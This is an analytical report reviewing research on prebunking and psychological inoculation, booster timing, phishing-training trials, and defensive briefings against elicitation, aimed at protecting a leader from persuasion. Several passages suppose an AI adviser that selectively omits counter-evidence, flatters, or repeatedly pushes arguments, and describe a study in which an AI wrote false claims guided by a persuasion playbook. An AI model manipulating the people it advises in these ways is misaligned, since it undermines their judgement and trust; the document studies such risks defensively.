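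The two sides are also partly measuring different things. The video studies test whether people can tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, and some of the manipulative posts make no false claim. The critics mostly test whether people can tell true news from false. Training could easily improve the first skill without improving the second. In a 2024 trial that Guo and colleagues cite, teaching people about emotional manipulation helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

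Prebunking videos do not always improve judgement. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, in *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*, tested three new videos, on polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. All three helped people detect manipulative content, but only the one on polarisation measurably improved their ability to tell it from harmless content.

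My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it treated either side as refuted, but the videos have the better case.

There is good evidence that prebunking games and videos teach people to recognise a manipulation technique, but the game *Bad News* probably improves people's judgement of true and false news only slightly, if at all.

### A playbook for defenders and attackers

Researchers usually choose which techniques to teach, but for *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo and colleagues drew theirs from 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They used a language model to help identify 48 persuasion strategies, which they sorted into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fabrication and appeals to fear.

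They turned this into a briefing and tested it on 749 American adults. People who received the full version read about the 13 groups, practised on three claims with feedback, and read a reminder that using a persuasive technique does not make a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 false ones on a seven-point scale. An AI model had written all the false claims.

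The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with none (d = 0.15), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The area-under-the-curve score, which Higham and colleagues prefer, rose from 0.76 to 0.80, an increase that was barely statistically significant before any correction for multiple tests.

The benefit came mostly from claims about unfamiliar topics, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. This makes sense, because someone who doesn't know the facts has little except a claim's presentation to judge it by. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have affected those answers, and the estimate for unfamiliar claims is imprecise.

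Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09, so the briefing did not make people more cynical. But participants may not have used it much. When explaining their ratings of false claims, those given the full briefing named one of the strategies in only 4.1% of explanations, compared with 1.3% for those without it.

The reminder may affect whether the briefing improves judgement. Guo and colleagues also tested the briefing on AI models playing survey respondents. Without the reminder, the responses of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed less belief in true claims but no less belief in false ones. With the reminder, the model became better at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers did not detect this effect of the reminder in people.

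Attackers can use the playbook too. To test the effect, Guo and colleagues had an AI model write 2,000 false claims, some with guidance from the playbook, and had simulated people rate how believable they were. The guidance raised the average rating from 2.68 to 2.94 on the seven-point scale. Simulated people who had received the full briefing rated the guided claims about 2.36 on average, lower than unbriefed ones rated claims written without the playbook.

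This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use AI to screen messages, but no human took part. The test also had no true claims, so the lower ratings could reflect general suspicion. The attacker had only the playbook and could not see which claims failed against a briefed reader and try again, as an adaptive persuader would.

### Does misinformation have recognisable marks?

A vaccine works because a virus carries molecules that the body's own cells lack and that the immune system can learn to recognise. Critics of psychological inoculation doubt that misinformation has anything equivalent. Stafford cites Dan Williams's essay *Misinformation is not a virus, and you cannot be vaccinated against it*. Comparing misinformation to a virus also makes people sound like passive victims, when they often seek out claims that suit them.

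Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* may fail to improve people's ability to tell real news from fake because real news can share the features the game teaches. They cite a study that found highly polarised coverage of COVID-19 in reputable newspapers, and polarisation is one of the game's six techniques. The figures from Guo and colleagues do not resolve this objection, because they come from claims that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, most of which were false or misleading. Many true statements also appeal to authority, such as those that begin "doctors recommend".

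A technique can be more common in false claims than in true ones and still be a poor sign that a claim is false. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 claims are false, and that emotional language appears in 60% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones. It would then appear in 30 false claims and 285 true ones, so more than nine in ten claims with emotional language would be true.

Van der Linden and colleagues reply that misinformation contains significantly more negative emotion than other content, and that people are more likely to accept it when they are emotional. They agree that a message can be emotional without being fallacious, but argue that the same facts can always be presented without exploiting people's feelings, and that official sources and people with good causes can be manipulative too. On this view, inoculation makes people aware when someone is exploiting their feelings and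 leaves them to decide whether the claim is true.

That is a reasonable defence of teaching people about manipulation, but it gives up some of the original promise. A leader usually needs to know whether a claim is true. If an adviser says that thousands will die unless the government evacuates a city tonight, the message is frightening and offers a stark choice, but it may be correct.

### Noticing a trick without being asked

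In most of these experiments, researchers ask participants to look for manipulation or judge whether a claim is believable. A leader in the middle of a conversation gets no such prompt. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether people who had learned about emotional manipulation would notice it unprompted, and found limited benefit (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*). However, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) found that inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation in a simulated feed, and was more effective than labelling posts as false, in a study of 2,430 people in Britain (*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*).

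Evidence from real social media is less informative. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran advertising campaigns on Twitter, now X, and found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. But only about 7.5% of the users they tracked are likely to have seen an advertisement, so the researchers could have missed an effect on those who did.

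People who can spot misinformation may still be persuaded by it. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, reviewed 80 experiments on media-literacy training, including inoculation. Most of the training helped people detect misinformation, but its effects on their attitudes were inconsistent.

A leader's staff might want to check whether training improved the leader's judgement or only raised suspicion. They could mix sound and misleading memos, some emotional and some dry in each group, and count how many of each the leader rejected before and after the training. But even with 100 sound and 100 misleading memos each time, one person's results would be so noisy that an improvement in discrimination (d′) from 1.1 to 1.5 could easily be due to chance. The staff would have to rely mainly on results from large groups of other people.

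## How long does the protection last?

A leader may meet an argument the day after a briefing refuted it, or three years later. Most inoculation experiments expose people to the opposing argument within minutes or days of the lesson, so they can't show whether the protection lasts longer. In most experiments with longer delays, it fades within weeks unless people practise what they learned.

In the largest of these studies, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). They tested a text, a game and a video, and followed people for about a month. Some participants received a booster, a later reminder or exercise meant to restore fading resistance.

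### A month of forgetting

The text warned people about the misleading climate petition described earlier and refuted it. The game was *Bad News*, and the video was a 30-second lesson on emotional language. The table gives each group's advantage over people who received no lesson, in standard deviations (d).

| Lesson | Straight after | 8 or 9 days later | 29 days later | 29 days later, with a booster in between |
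|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Video, followed at once by a test | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days and much less in the following three weeks. Maertens and colleagues compare the decline to an exponential forgetting curve, but an exponential that halves every eight days would have left an effect of only about 0.06 after 29 days. The actual curve seems to flatten, though its shape is uncertain because the effect was measured on three dates with different people each time.

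The researchers had expected the text's effect to be gone by day 29. The effect was still statistically significant, but a Bayesian analysis found the result only about twice as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. Like the earlier climate experiment, the study measured people's estimates of the scientific consensus, and the text had told them the figure. Someone who remembered the number would have scored well without having learned anything about resisting a petition.

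For the game, the researchers analysed only the ratings of misleading posts, so the figures may partly reflect a general rise in suspicion. The booster was a five-minute version with a new scenario. It improved players' memory of the original game, but three weeks later the researchers could not show that it had preserved the effect. They had wanted 220 people per group but got about 135, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

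Many participants in all three experiments dropped out before the final test, including 60% of those in the experiment with video boosters. Dropout rates were similar across groups, which keeps the comparisons reasonably fair. But the people who stayed may have been unusually conscientious and may have remembered more than most people would.

### Memory or motivation?

Maertens and colleagues compared three explanations of why protection lasts. In the motivation model, people resist for as long as they feel a belief is under threat and want to defend it. In the memory model, they resist for as long as they remember the lesson. In the combined model, motivation helps people learn and remember the lesson, and memory determines how long the protection lasts.

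The researchers measured memory with factual questions about the lesson, such as which example the video had used. They measured motivation by asking whether thinking about misinformation made people want to resist it and feel ready to argue back. Memory consistently predicted resistance better than motivation did. Motivation also predicted resistance in the text and video experiments, but in the game experiment it seemed to help only by improving memory. Most of this evidence is correlational, and attentive people may do better on both the memory and resistance tests.

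The video experiment with 2,220 people came closer to testing the cause. Nine days after the first video, some participants saw it again. Others saw a "threat booster", which used emotional music and warned of manipulation online without explaining how it works. A third group saw a "memory booster", which explained the technique again without the music or the warnings.

Twenty days later, people who had seen the memory booster were the best at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones (d = 0.44). The threat booster (0.26) and the repeated video (0.25) did little better than no booster (0.23). Based on the published figures, the memory booster's lead over no booster is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

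The threat booster did not make people more motivated, so we can't tell from the experiment whether stronger motivation would have helped. John Banas, who refereed the paper, doubted that the booster could ever have worked. In the published *Peer Review File*, he points out that threat is supposed to make people think an argument through, and this video gave them nothing to think through. An email telling a minister to "stay vigilant" doesn't give them an argument to think through either.

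Memory does not fully explain why the memory booster worked, either. People who saw the original video twice remembered slightly more of it than people who saw the memory booster. On the 12-question test, they answered an average of 0.66 more questions correctly than people who had no booster, compared with 0.54 more for the memory booster group. Yet they were hardly any better at spotting manipulation than people who had no booster. Perhaps hearing the technique explained in a different way helped people apply what they had learned, and a quiz about the video's contents would not measure that.

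Research on corrections, which come after a false claim instead of before it, also supports the memory account. Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2022) had 612 people rate 16 false and 16 true claims, told them which were which, and tested them again a month later. The share of people who had forgotten what they were told quadrupled, while the share who remembered that a claim was false but believed it anyway stayed about the same. Those who went back to their old beliefs mostly did so because they had forgotten the correction, and few seem to have rejected it.

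These results do not fit well with McGuire's suggestion that protection grows for some days before it fades. Maertens and colleagues found only decline, and suspect that earlier studies were too small to measure accurately how protection changes over time. But McGuire's suggestion was about protection against new arguments that attack beliefs nobody had ever questioned, and none of these experiments tested that.

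### When the test is part of the treatment

People usually remember something better after recalling or using it. This makes it hard to measure how long protection lasts, because a test given straight after a lesson also serves as practice.

Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, measured how much an immediate test prolongs the protection. People who watched an inoculation video and rated social media posts straight away were still better than a control group two days later at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42). Those who watched the same video but rated no posts until two days later did no better than people who had never seen it (d = 0.01). The true effect in the first group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, but a second experiment, which used a game, gave very similar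 results. In that experiment, the immediate test also strengthened people's memory of the lesson.

This changes how to read the video results in the table, because everyone in that experiment took a test on the first day. When Maertens and colleagues showed people a video without an immediate test, the effect was no longer significant within two weeks. Their conclusion that videos can work for a month therefore applies to people who practise immediately, but people who see an advertisement on YouTube normally don't.

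One test may not be enough to maintain protection for longer periods. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Maertens, Roozenbeek and two colleagues had people play either *Bad News* or Tetris. They tested players straight after the game in two experiments, then three more times over about three months in one and again only after two months in the other.

According to the study's supplementary tables, *Bad News* players who took repeated tests lowered their ratings of fake headlines by 0.53 points more than Tetris players on a seven-point scale, both straight after the game and three months later. Without repeated tests, the difference shrank from about 0.4 points to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant. A further experiment, which used different headlines at the follow-up, suggested that players were not just remembering their earlier answers.

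The tables also give some evidence on whether the game teaches judgement or suspicion. In the experiment with repeated tests, *Bad News* players at first lowered their ratings of real headlines too, by 0.43 points more than Tetris players did. After three months this difference was only 0.15 points, although the effect on fake headlines had not changed. Suspicion may therefore fade faster than the ability to recognise a fake. But the experiment used only three real headlines, only 118 people finished it, and the researchers themselves consider the real-news measure unreliable.

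The American Psychological Association's consensus statement is more optimistic than these results justify. In it, van der Linden and colleagues write that the effects last at least a week, and three months or more with brief reminders. The experiments by Capewell and colleagues suggest that the effects may last less than a week in people who never practise.

### Fake comments and a two-week limit

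Most of the studies above come from one network of researchers, many of them at Cambridge. A German-language team, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), found even less lasting protection in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, a study of astroturfing (faking public support for an opinion). They showed 2,353 people fictitious Facebook news items with comments that cast doubt on Russian or Syrian responsibility for three events, including the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in Salisbury.

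In one experiment on astroturfing comments, some participants received only a warning before reading the comments. Others read a refutation of the arguments in the comments, or of different arguments. Only the refutation of the same arguments worked, and its effect had vanished after two weeks, according to a summary by EU vs Disinfo, the EU project that tracks Russian disinformation. Zerback and Töpfl found the same pattern in what readers thought other people believed (*The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*).

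The timing fits the meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which also pointed to protection fading after about two weeks. The failure of the other refutations conflicts with their finding that refuting one argument usually helped against others. A leader's staff could cautiously conclude that a general lesson may not cover a particular argument, and that even a precise refutation needs repeating. Zerback and colleagues likewise recommend continuous campaigns on specific issues.

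Protection can weaken sharply over time. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* (2024) cites one effect that fell from d = 0.95 to 0.28 within a week, and media-literacy training in India whose effect fell from 0.13 to 0.05.

### A schedule for boosters

The measured curves suggest a rough timetable. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the last two rows are partly guesswork.

| When | What the leader does | Why then |
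|---|---|---|
| Same day | Takes the lesson and applies it at once to new examples | Without this, the effect of a video was gone in two days |
| 7 to 10 days later | Hears the explanation again in different words, then does another exercise | The memory booster worked at this interval |
| One month after the lesson | Repeats the exercise with new examples | By then the text had lost more than half its effect |
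| Every month after that | The same | Repeated tests kept up the game's effect for three months |
| A day or two before an important decision | Goes over the arguments likely to come up | Protection seems to fall fastest at first |

The sessions can be short. In one experiment by Maertens and colleagues, a 30-second video worked as well as the full version, which lasted almost two minutes. Five minutes of sessions a month would add up to five hours over a five-year term.

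The leader should try to recall the answer before hearing it. For the rule about cyberattacks, an aide might ask why 200 correct recommendations don't prove that human review is useless. If the leader can't say, the aide explains the answer again and repeats the question the following week. The exercises should also include sound arguments, so that the leader isn't rewarded for rejecting everything.

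### Years in office

Apart from the five-month Instagram poll described earlier, the longest follow-up in these data is about three months. A four-year term is about fifty times as long as the 29 days that Maertens and colleagues covered.

An anonymous referee objected to the researchers calling a month "long-term", and thought the comparison with vaccination unfair because the effects were so small by then. The researchers replied that in memory research anything beyond a few seconds counts as long-term, but they added that psychological inoculation generally protects less than a vaccine and wears off sooner. They also thought it very likely that someone who had more than five boosters would stay protected for many months. This prediction is reasonable because forgetting usually slows when people return to the same material several times, but the researchers have not tested it.

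We also don't know whether a busy leader would still take the exercise seriously in its third year, or would learn to pass it without thinking. Even a perfectly remembered lesson could go out of date if persuaders change their methods. In these experiments, people faced a single test or attack after a delay, whereas an AI adviser could raise the same argument every week.

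## Does proving to people that they can be fooled make them harder to fool?

A busy leader is unlikely to keep doing monthly exercises against a danger that seems to threaten only other people. Some psychologists have tried to dispel this illusion of invulnerability by fooling people and then telling them they had been fooled. In experiments with advertisements, this made people more resistant. Many employers do something similar with fake phishing emails, but the results are much weaker.

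### Doctors and drug companies

*Of principles and pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001) surveyed 117 young doctors at a university-based training programme about gifts and other promotions from drug companies, and 105 replied. Only 39% said that promotions influenced their own prescribing, but 84% thought promotions influenced other doctors, according to *Drug Industry Influence on Medical Residents*, a summary by the American consumer group Public Citizen.

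The two figures could both be right. If promotions influenced 39% of doctors, every doctor in the survey could correctly say that promotions influenced some of the others. But the gap suggests that many of these doctors thought they were harder to influence than their colleagues, and most of them can't have been right about that. Some also said they had accepted, or would accept, gifts they considered inappropriate, and a doctor who thinks a free lunch has no effect has little reason to turn it down.

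Almost all of these doctors had received little or no teaching about how to deal with the industry. But a lecture might not have helped much if each of them had assumed it was about other doctors.

### Three experiments with advertisements

*Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments on advertisements that use authority figures. The researchers taught people to ask whether the authority was legitimate. In a later chapter, *Creating Critical Consumers* (2004), Sagarin and Cialdini contrast the US Surgeon General with an actor who plays a doctor on television. Both may look authoritative when they discuss a medical product, but only the Surgeon General knows about medicine.

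In the first experiment, the lesson made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and advertisements with legitimate ones more persuasive. People seem to have become better at telling the two apart, rather than more suspicious in general. Sagarin and Cialdini set out to reduce gullibility but found it far easier to reduce misplaced scepticism. They suggest that following a simple rule for deciding what to accept takes less effort than constant resistance.

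People who have just learned a rule may apply it only because the experimenter expects them to. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore tested people again days later, outside the laboratory, and the lesson still had an effect. It also worked on advertisements they had not seen in training.

In the third experiment, the researchers also showed participants that they had just fallen for a misleading advertisement, and this produced the most resistance. Sagarin and colleagues concluded that people need to recognise both that a persuader is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that the manipulation could work on them personally, not just on people in general.

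*Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement* (Coutinho and Sagarin, 2007) extended the idea to false claims of scarcity, such as a shop's warning that only three items are left when the storeroom is full. Some of the participants, all first-year psychology students, saw unambiguous proof that such advertisements had misled them. A second group only read that advertisers use the tactic, and a third read this and also rated how convincing they found a set of advertisements. All three groups then learned two rules for telling honest scarcity claims from dishonest ones. The students who had seen proof of their own mistake were substantially more resistant afterwards.

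Because all three groups learned the same rules, the experience of being wrong probably made the difference. But students who have just heard that an advertisement fooled them have a reason to call the next one manipulative, whatever they privately think of it. The delayed test in 2002 doesn't rule this out, because it was part of the second experiment, before the researchers added the demonstration. Sagarin also worked on both studies, so the second study is not an independent check on the first.

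The rule about authorities would not help much with an AI adviser. The adviser may well pass the test because it knows more about the subject than anyone else present, but still leave out the facts that count against its recommendation.

### Fake phishing emails

A phishing email tries to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks sees a page explaining that the email was a test and how to spot the next one. As in the experiments with advertisements, people learn that they have been fooled and then get a lesson, but here researchers can observe what people do at work instead of asking for their opinions.

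One of the largest trials took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a Californian healthcare organisation. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), followed 19,789 employees, who received one fake email a month for eight months. The organisation randomly divided them into five groups. Employees in four groups saw some version of a training page when they clicked, and the control group saw only an error message. The table covers five of the ten emails and shows how many people clicked on each.

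| Subject of the email | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |

Across all ten emails, training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. An attacker who switched from the email about a login problem to the one about holiday policy would have raised that share by many times 1.7 points.

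The benefit was small partly because most employees didn't see the lesson in any given month. Only about 10% clicked on a typical email, and only those who clicked saw the lesson. The share who had clicked at least once rose from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, so in a typical later month perhaps 30% had already seen the page. If the page helped only those people, an average benefit of 1.7 points across everyone means a benefit of roughly 6 points for each of them. This rough estimate suggests that the demonstration helped the people who experienced it more than the overall result implies.

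More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the lesson in only 24% of cases. Those who completed an interactive lesson, which had questions to answer, had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than others in the interactive groups. But employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue that careful people would also have finished the static lessons, which had no questions, and finishing those brought no such benefit. This is a reasonable argument for interactive lessons, though a trial that assigned people to complete them would be better evidence.

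### When the lesson makes people feel safe

In an earlier trial, training made people more likely to fall for phishing emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month trial in which more than 14,000 employees of a large company received eight fake phishing emails. Only half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. In that group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without the page.

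A questionnaire at the end offered a possible explanation. Among those who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack, and so taken the page as a sign that they were protected rather than that they could be fooled.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) then tried to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of being reminded that phishing exists. The researchers sent three fake phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Among people who fell for at least one email, about ten of the 127 in the control group, who were never told of their mistake, fell for all three. Only one of the 151 who saw a training page fell for all three, as did two of the 136 who saw no training page but received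 a message the next morning saying that they had failed a test.

The lesson therefore seems to have helped little more than simply telling employees they had failed. Even employees who had repeatedly failed told interviewers that the training page contained nothing new or useful. Lain and colleagues conclude that people fall for phishing more from inattention than from lack of knowledge, and that the tests help by reminding them to be careful. But the message the next morning also went to the employee's manager and threatened compulsory training after a second failure, so some people may have been more worried about their manager than about phishing.

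The time between emails may explain why the trials disagree. Training helped when the emails came about two weeks apart, helped slightly when they came monthly, and did harm when they came about every two months. Perhaps the reminder fades within weeks while the false sense of safety lasts longer. This is only a guess, because the trials differed in many other ways, but it fits the rapid forgetting that Maertens and colleagues found with prebunking.

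Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) also found signs of harm in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, a study of 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees. They estimate that clicking on one and seeing the training page raised a person's chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The range is wide because some people are always more likely to click, and it is hard to separate that from the effect of an earlier click. The study also had no control group, since everyone who clicked saw a training page.

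Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no consequences teaches people that clicking is harmless. The increase almost disappeared when the page explained the feelings or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and told people how to report the next one. This is useful advice for anyone designing a demonstration, but the evidence is weak because those pages appeared only after emails that appealed to curiosity, and people who fell for those emails were less likely to repeat the mistake anyway.

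Hydari and colleagues found that people who had fallen for a trick were especially likely to fall for the same trick again. The estimated increase in clicking was 11.1 points when the next email used the same tactics, compared with 4.1 points when it used entirely different ones. Some people may have a lasting weakness for a particular kind of email, and a short explanation may not cure it.

### A safe demonstration for a leader

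A leader could have a private lesson with enough time to pay attention, which few of these employees had. The difficulty is convincing the leader that they were fooled. Clicking on a fake link is plainly a mistake, but someone who changes their mind after talking with an AI can say that its arguments were good, and may be right.

One solution would be to choose the AI's side at random. An aide could pick six minor questions on which the leader has no strong view and no decision to make, such as whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year. For each question, the aide tosses a coin to choose a side, and the AI argues for it using only accurate facts. The leader rates their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation, and learns about the coin tosses at the end. Six 15-minute conversations would take an hour and a half in total, and could be spread over a fortnight.

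If the coin had no effect on the leader's opinions, the chance of them moving towards the AI's side all six times would be 1 in 64. A leader who did move all six times would therefore have strong evidence that the AI could push them towards whichever side the coin assigned it. The leader needn't be gullible for this to happen, because any sensible person who hears several good facts on one side and none on the other will move a little towards it. That should make the result less humiliating and harder to dismiss. The exercise also fairly represents what a dishonest adviser could do without lying.

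The leader should agree to the exercise in advance without knowing which conversations belong to it. The employees in the phishing trials generally knew that their employers ran such tests, but not when to expect them. A surprise test on real government business would be reckless, because the leader might act on the advice before anyone revealed the test. Afterwards, an aide should give the leader the best case for the other side of each of the six questions, so that the leader is not left with opinions that were chosen by coin toss.

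Embarrassment is a serious risk. Some employees feel judged or shamed when they fail a phishing test, and a head of government has more to lose if a score leaks. A leader who feels ambushed may also attack the test or the aide who arranged it instead of learning from the result. It would help if the leader first saw the scores in private, and if senior colleagues had taken the same test. The aide should then destroy the records, since a list of the arguments that moved a prime minister would be very useful to anyone who wanted to persuade them again.

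In light of the 2021 trial, the explanation afterwards should make clear that nobody stepped in to protect the leader and that nobody would have done so in a real case. It should also point out what made each argument persuasive and give the leader something specific to do next time. Where an employee would report the email, a leader might, before signing anything, ask an aide who has not seen the conversation to argue the other side. Sagarin and Cialdini's results suggest adding some conversations in which the AI gives a fair account of both sides, so that the leader also practises accepting good advice.

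A leader who passes may be in more danger than one who fails. At UC San Diego Health, hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and then clicked on the eighth. This shows how little a good record proves, but not that success had made them careless, because the eighth email may have been more tempting. Passing the coin test also proves little. If an AI can move a particular leader its way three times out of four, it will still fail at least once in six tries about 82% of the time. The leader would then pass, and might conclude that the AI cannot influence them.

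The aide should therefore describe a pass only as a result for one AI on six subjects, and repeat the test when a more persuasive model appears. Even then, the test would miss influence that does not depend on argument, such as flattery that the leader never notices.

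## What are officials taught about being targeted, and does it work?

Intelligence officers use flattery too, and security services have warned officials about it since the Cold War. In an old guide to Soviet methods, the FBI explained that a spy who finds a dissatisfied American will exploit that grievance, according to MuckRock's *Read the FBI's guide to how Soviet spies recruit American assets*. The FBI told readers to avoid meetings with spies, report any that happened, and never handle an approach alone.

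Today's equivalent is the defensive briefing, in which a security service warns an official about how foreign agents may approach, question or recruit them. Unlike psychologists' games and videos, the briefing usually comes with a duty to report any approach. The services have published a good deal about what they teach, but much less about whether it works.

### A thirteen-minute briefing

On 17 August 2016, FBI agent Joe Pientka briefed Donald Trump, then the Republican presidential candidate, and his advisers Chris Christie and Michael Flynn. The briefing took about 13 minutes, including questions. Pientka's record of it is among the papers that Ratcliffe (2020) declassified as US director of national intelligence.

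Pientka told the three men that foreign intelligence services would soon target them, if they weren't already doing so, because the men were about to receive classified information. He explained that some intelligence officers pose as diplomats, while others pose as tourists, students or businesspeople and are harder to detect. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would try to recruit the men themselves. Their staff, domestic help, business associates and friends were easier targets. But foreign officers would still approach the three men to draw out information and assess them, and would try to learn where they held private conversations.

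Trump asked whether the Russians were worse than the Chinese, and Pientka replied that both were bad. Pientka's summary includes no advice on how to answer a suspicious question, and nobody practised answering one. The session was therefore closer to forewarning than to inoculation.

Hillary Clinton and both vice-presidential candidates received similar briefings, according to Brower (2017), who was answering a senator's questions on the FBI's behalf. The FBI could brief anyone with information of value to foreign intelligence, including private citizens, but it had no specific policy on when to do so. Brower wrote that briefings often help people defend themselves, but that the FBI knew of no action resulting from the 2016 briefings. They may still have worked, since a candidate who became more careful on the telephone would have had no reason to tell the FBI.

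Officials may also receive a warning about a particular threat. In its 2019 reply to the US Justice Department's inspector general, the FBI reserved the term "defensive briefing" for such warnings. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the FBI considered giving the Trump campaign one in July 2016 but decided against it because it might tip off wrongdoers. The inspector general told senators that the FBI had also used the August briefing for an investigation. A leader who thinks the briefer may be collecting evidence is unlikely to admit having said too much.

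### The duty to report

Since June 2017, ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* has set common US government reporting rules for people, including contractors, who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive post. Before a private trip abroad, they must submit an itinerary, get approval and attend a security briefing. They must report unofficial contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service, and any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or the exchange of personal information. People with access to classified information must also report attempts to draw information out of them.

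The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, tells its staff in *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* that a report on a suspected intelligence contact should give the names, the dates, what happened and whether further contact is likely. ODNI says that reporting promptly brings help before the situation gets worse. It also says that after several espionage cases, co-workers said they had noticed odd behaviour but hadn't known how or to whom to report it.

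Britain's best-known campaign warns about people who use fake profiles on sites such as LinkedIn to offer "unique" business opportunities to those with access to secrets. *Think before you link*, a briefing pack from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), sets out four steps: recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to a security manager and remove it from your network. The FBI's leaflet *Think Before You Link* lists the same steps. When Britain added an app in 2022, ministers said that spies and other malicious actors had targeted more than 10,000 British nationals online in a year (the UK government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online*).

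### Giving away more than you realise

Most people who target officials don't start by asking for secrets. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines elicitation as collecting information that is not readily available, without raising suspicion that anyone is after specific facts. A stranger at a reception who wants to know when a sanctions decision is due might tell a minister he has heard that it won't come before the spring. The minister may correct him without thinking, because people like to seem well informed. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, by Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, lists other methods, such as pretending to be ignorant, appearing to confide in the target, or criticising the target's employer so that they defend it.

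Psychologists have studied a version of elicitation based on the methods of Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War. Scharff was friendly and gave prisoners the impression that he already knew most of what they could tell him. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says Scharff made claims for prisoners to confirm or deny instead of asking direct questions. When a prisoner told him something new and important, he treated it as trivial or already known.

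In the experiments, volunteers play informants who know about a planned terrorist attack and are willing to reveal some of what they know. In the first study in the thesis *Eliciting human intelligence*, interviewers telephoned 60 volunteers. Those interviewed with the Scharff technique revealed more new information than those asked direct questions. They also underestimated how much they had revealed, while those asked direct questions overestimated it.

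Later results were less uniform. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, which tested 180 volunteers in groups of three, both techniques produced the same amount of new information. The Scharff groups again underestimated their own contributions, and overestimated what their colleagues had revealed. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (2017), the technique produced more information over three interviews, but the underestimate was not statistically significant. Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, pooled the research and concluded that both effects are real, though he wants measures closer to practical outcomes.

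Elicitation is a problem for any system that relies on reporting, because people can report only conversations they found suspicious, and a skilled elicitor leaves them believing they said very little.

Telling people how to resist may not help much either. In *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter‐interrogation strategies*, Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020) told half of 120 volunteers to think carefully about what the interviewer already knew and to offer only that. When these volunteers faced the Scharff technique, they tried more countermeasures than the others. But they offered no more of what the interviewer already knew (1.62 pieces on average, against 1.65), and both interview methods still seemed to work about as well at getting new information.

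The likely reason is that the advice depends on judging what the interviewer knows, and the Scharff technique distorts that judgement. However, the volunteers received only information, and Rantamäki and colleagues suggest testing more thorough training.

### Do briefings change what people do?

CPNI, which designed Britain's campaign, described the launch as a success mainly because it reached so many people. Its *Think Before You Link* (2021) reports an audience of more than 450,000 civil servants, a 3,630% rise in website visitors and over 1,100 video downloads in a day. The current briefing pack recommends better measures, including statistics on reporting and follow-up surveys, but even these wouldn't show how many people had avoided recruitment.

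In a survey of 2,000 British professionals four years later, more than half weren't confident they could spot a fake profile, and about a quarter were unprepared for the risk, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause of* (2025). The researchers concluded that leaving people to police themselves isn't working well. But the published summary doesn't compare people who had seen the campaign with people who hadn't, so the campaign may have helped those it reached.

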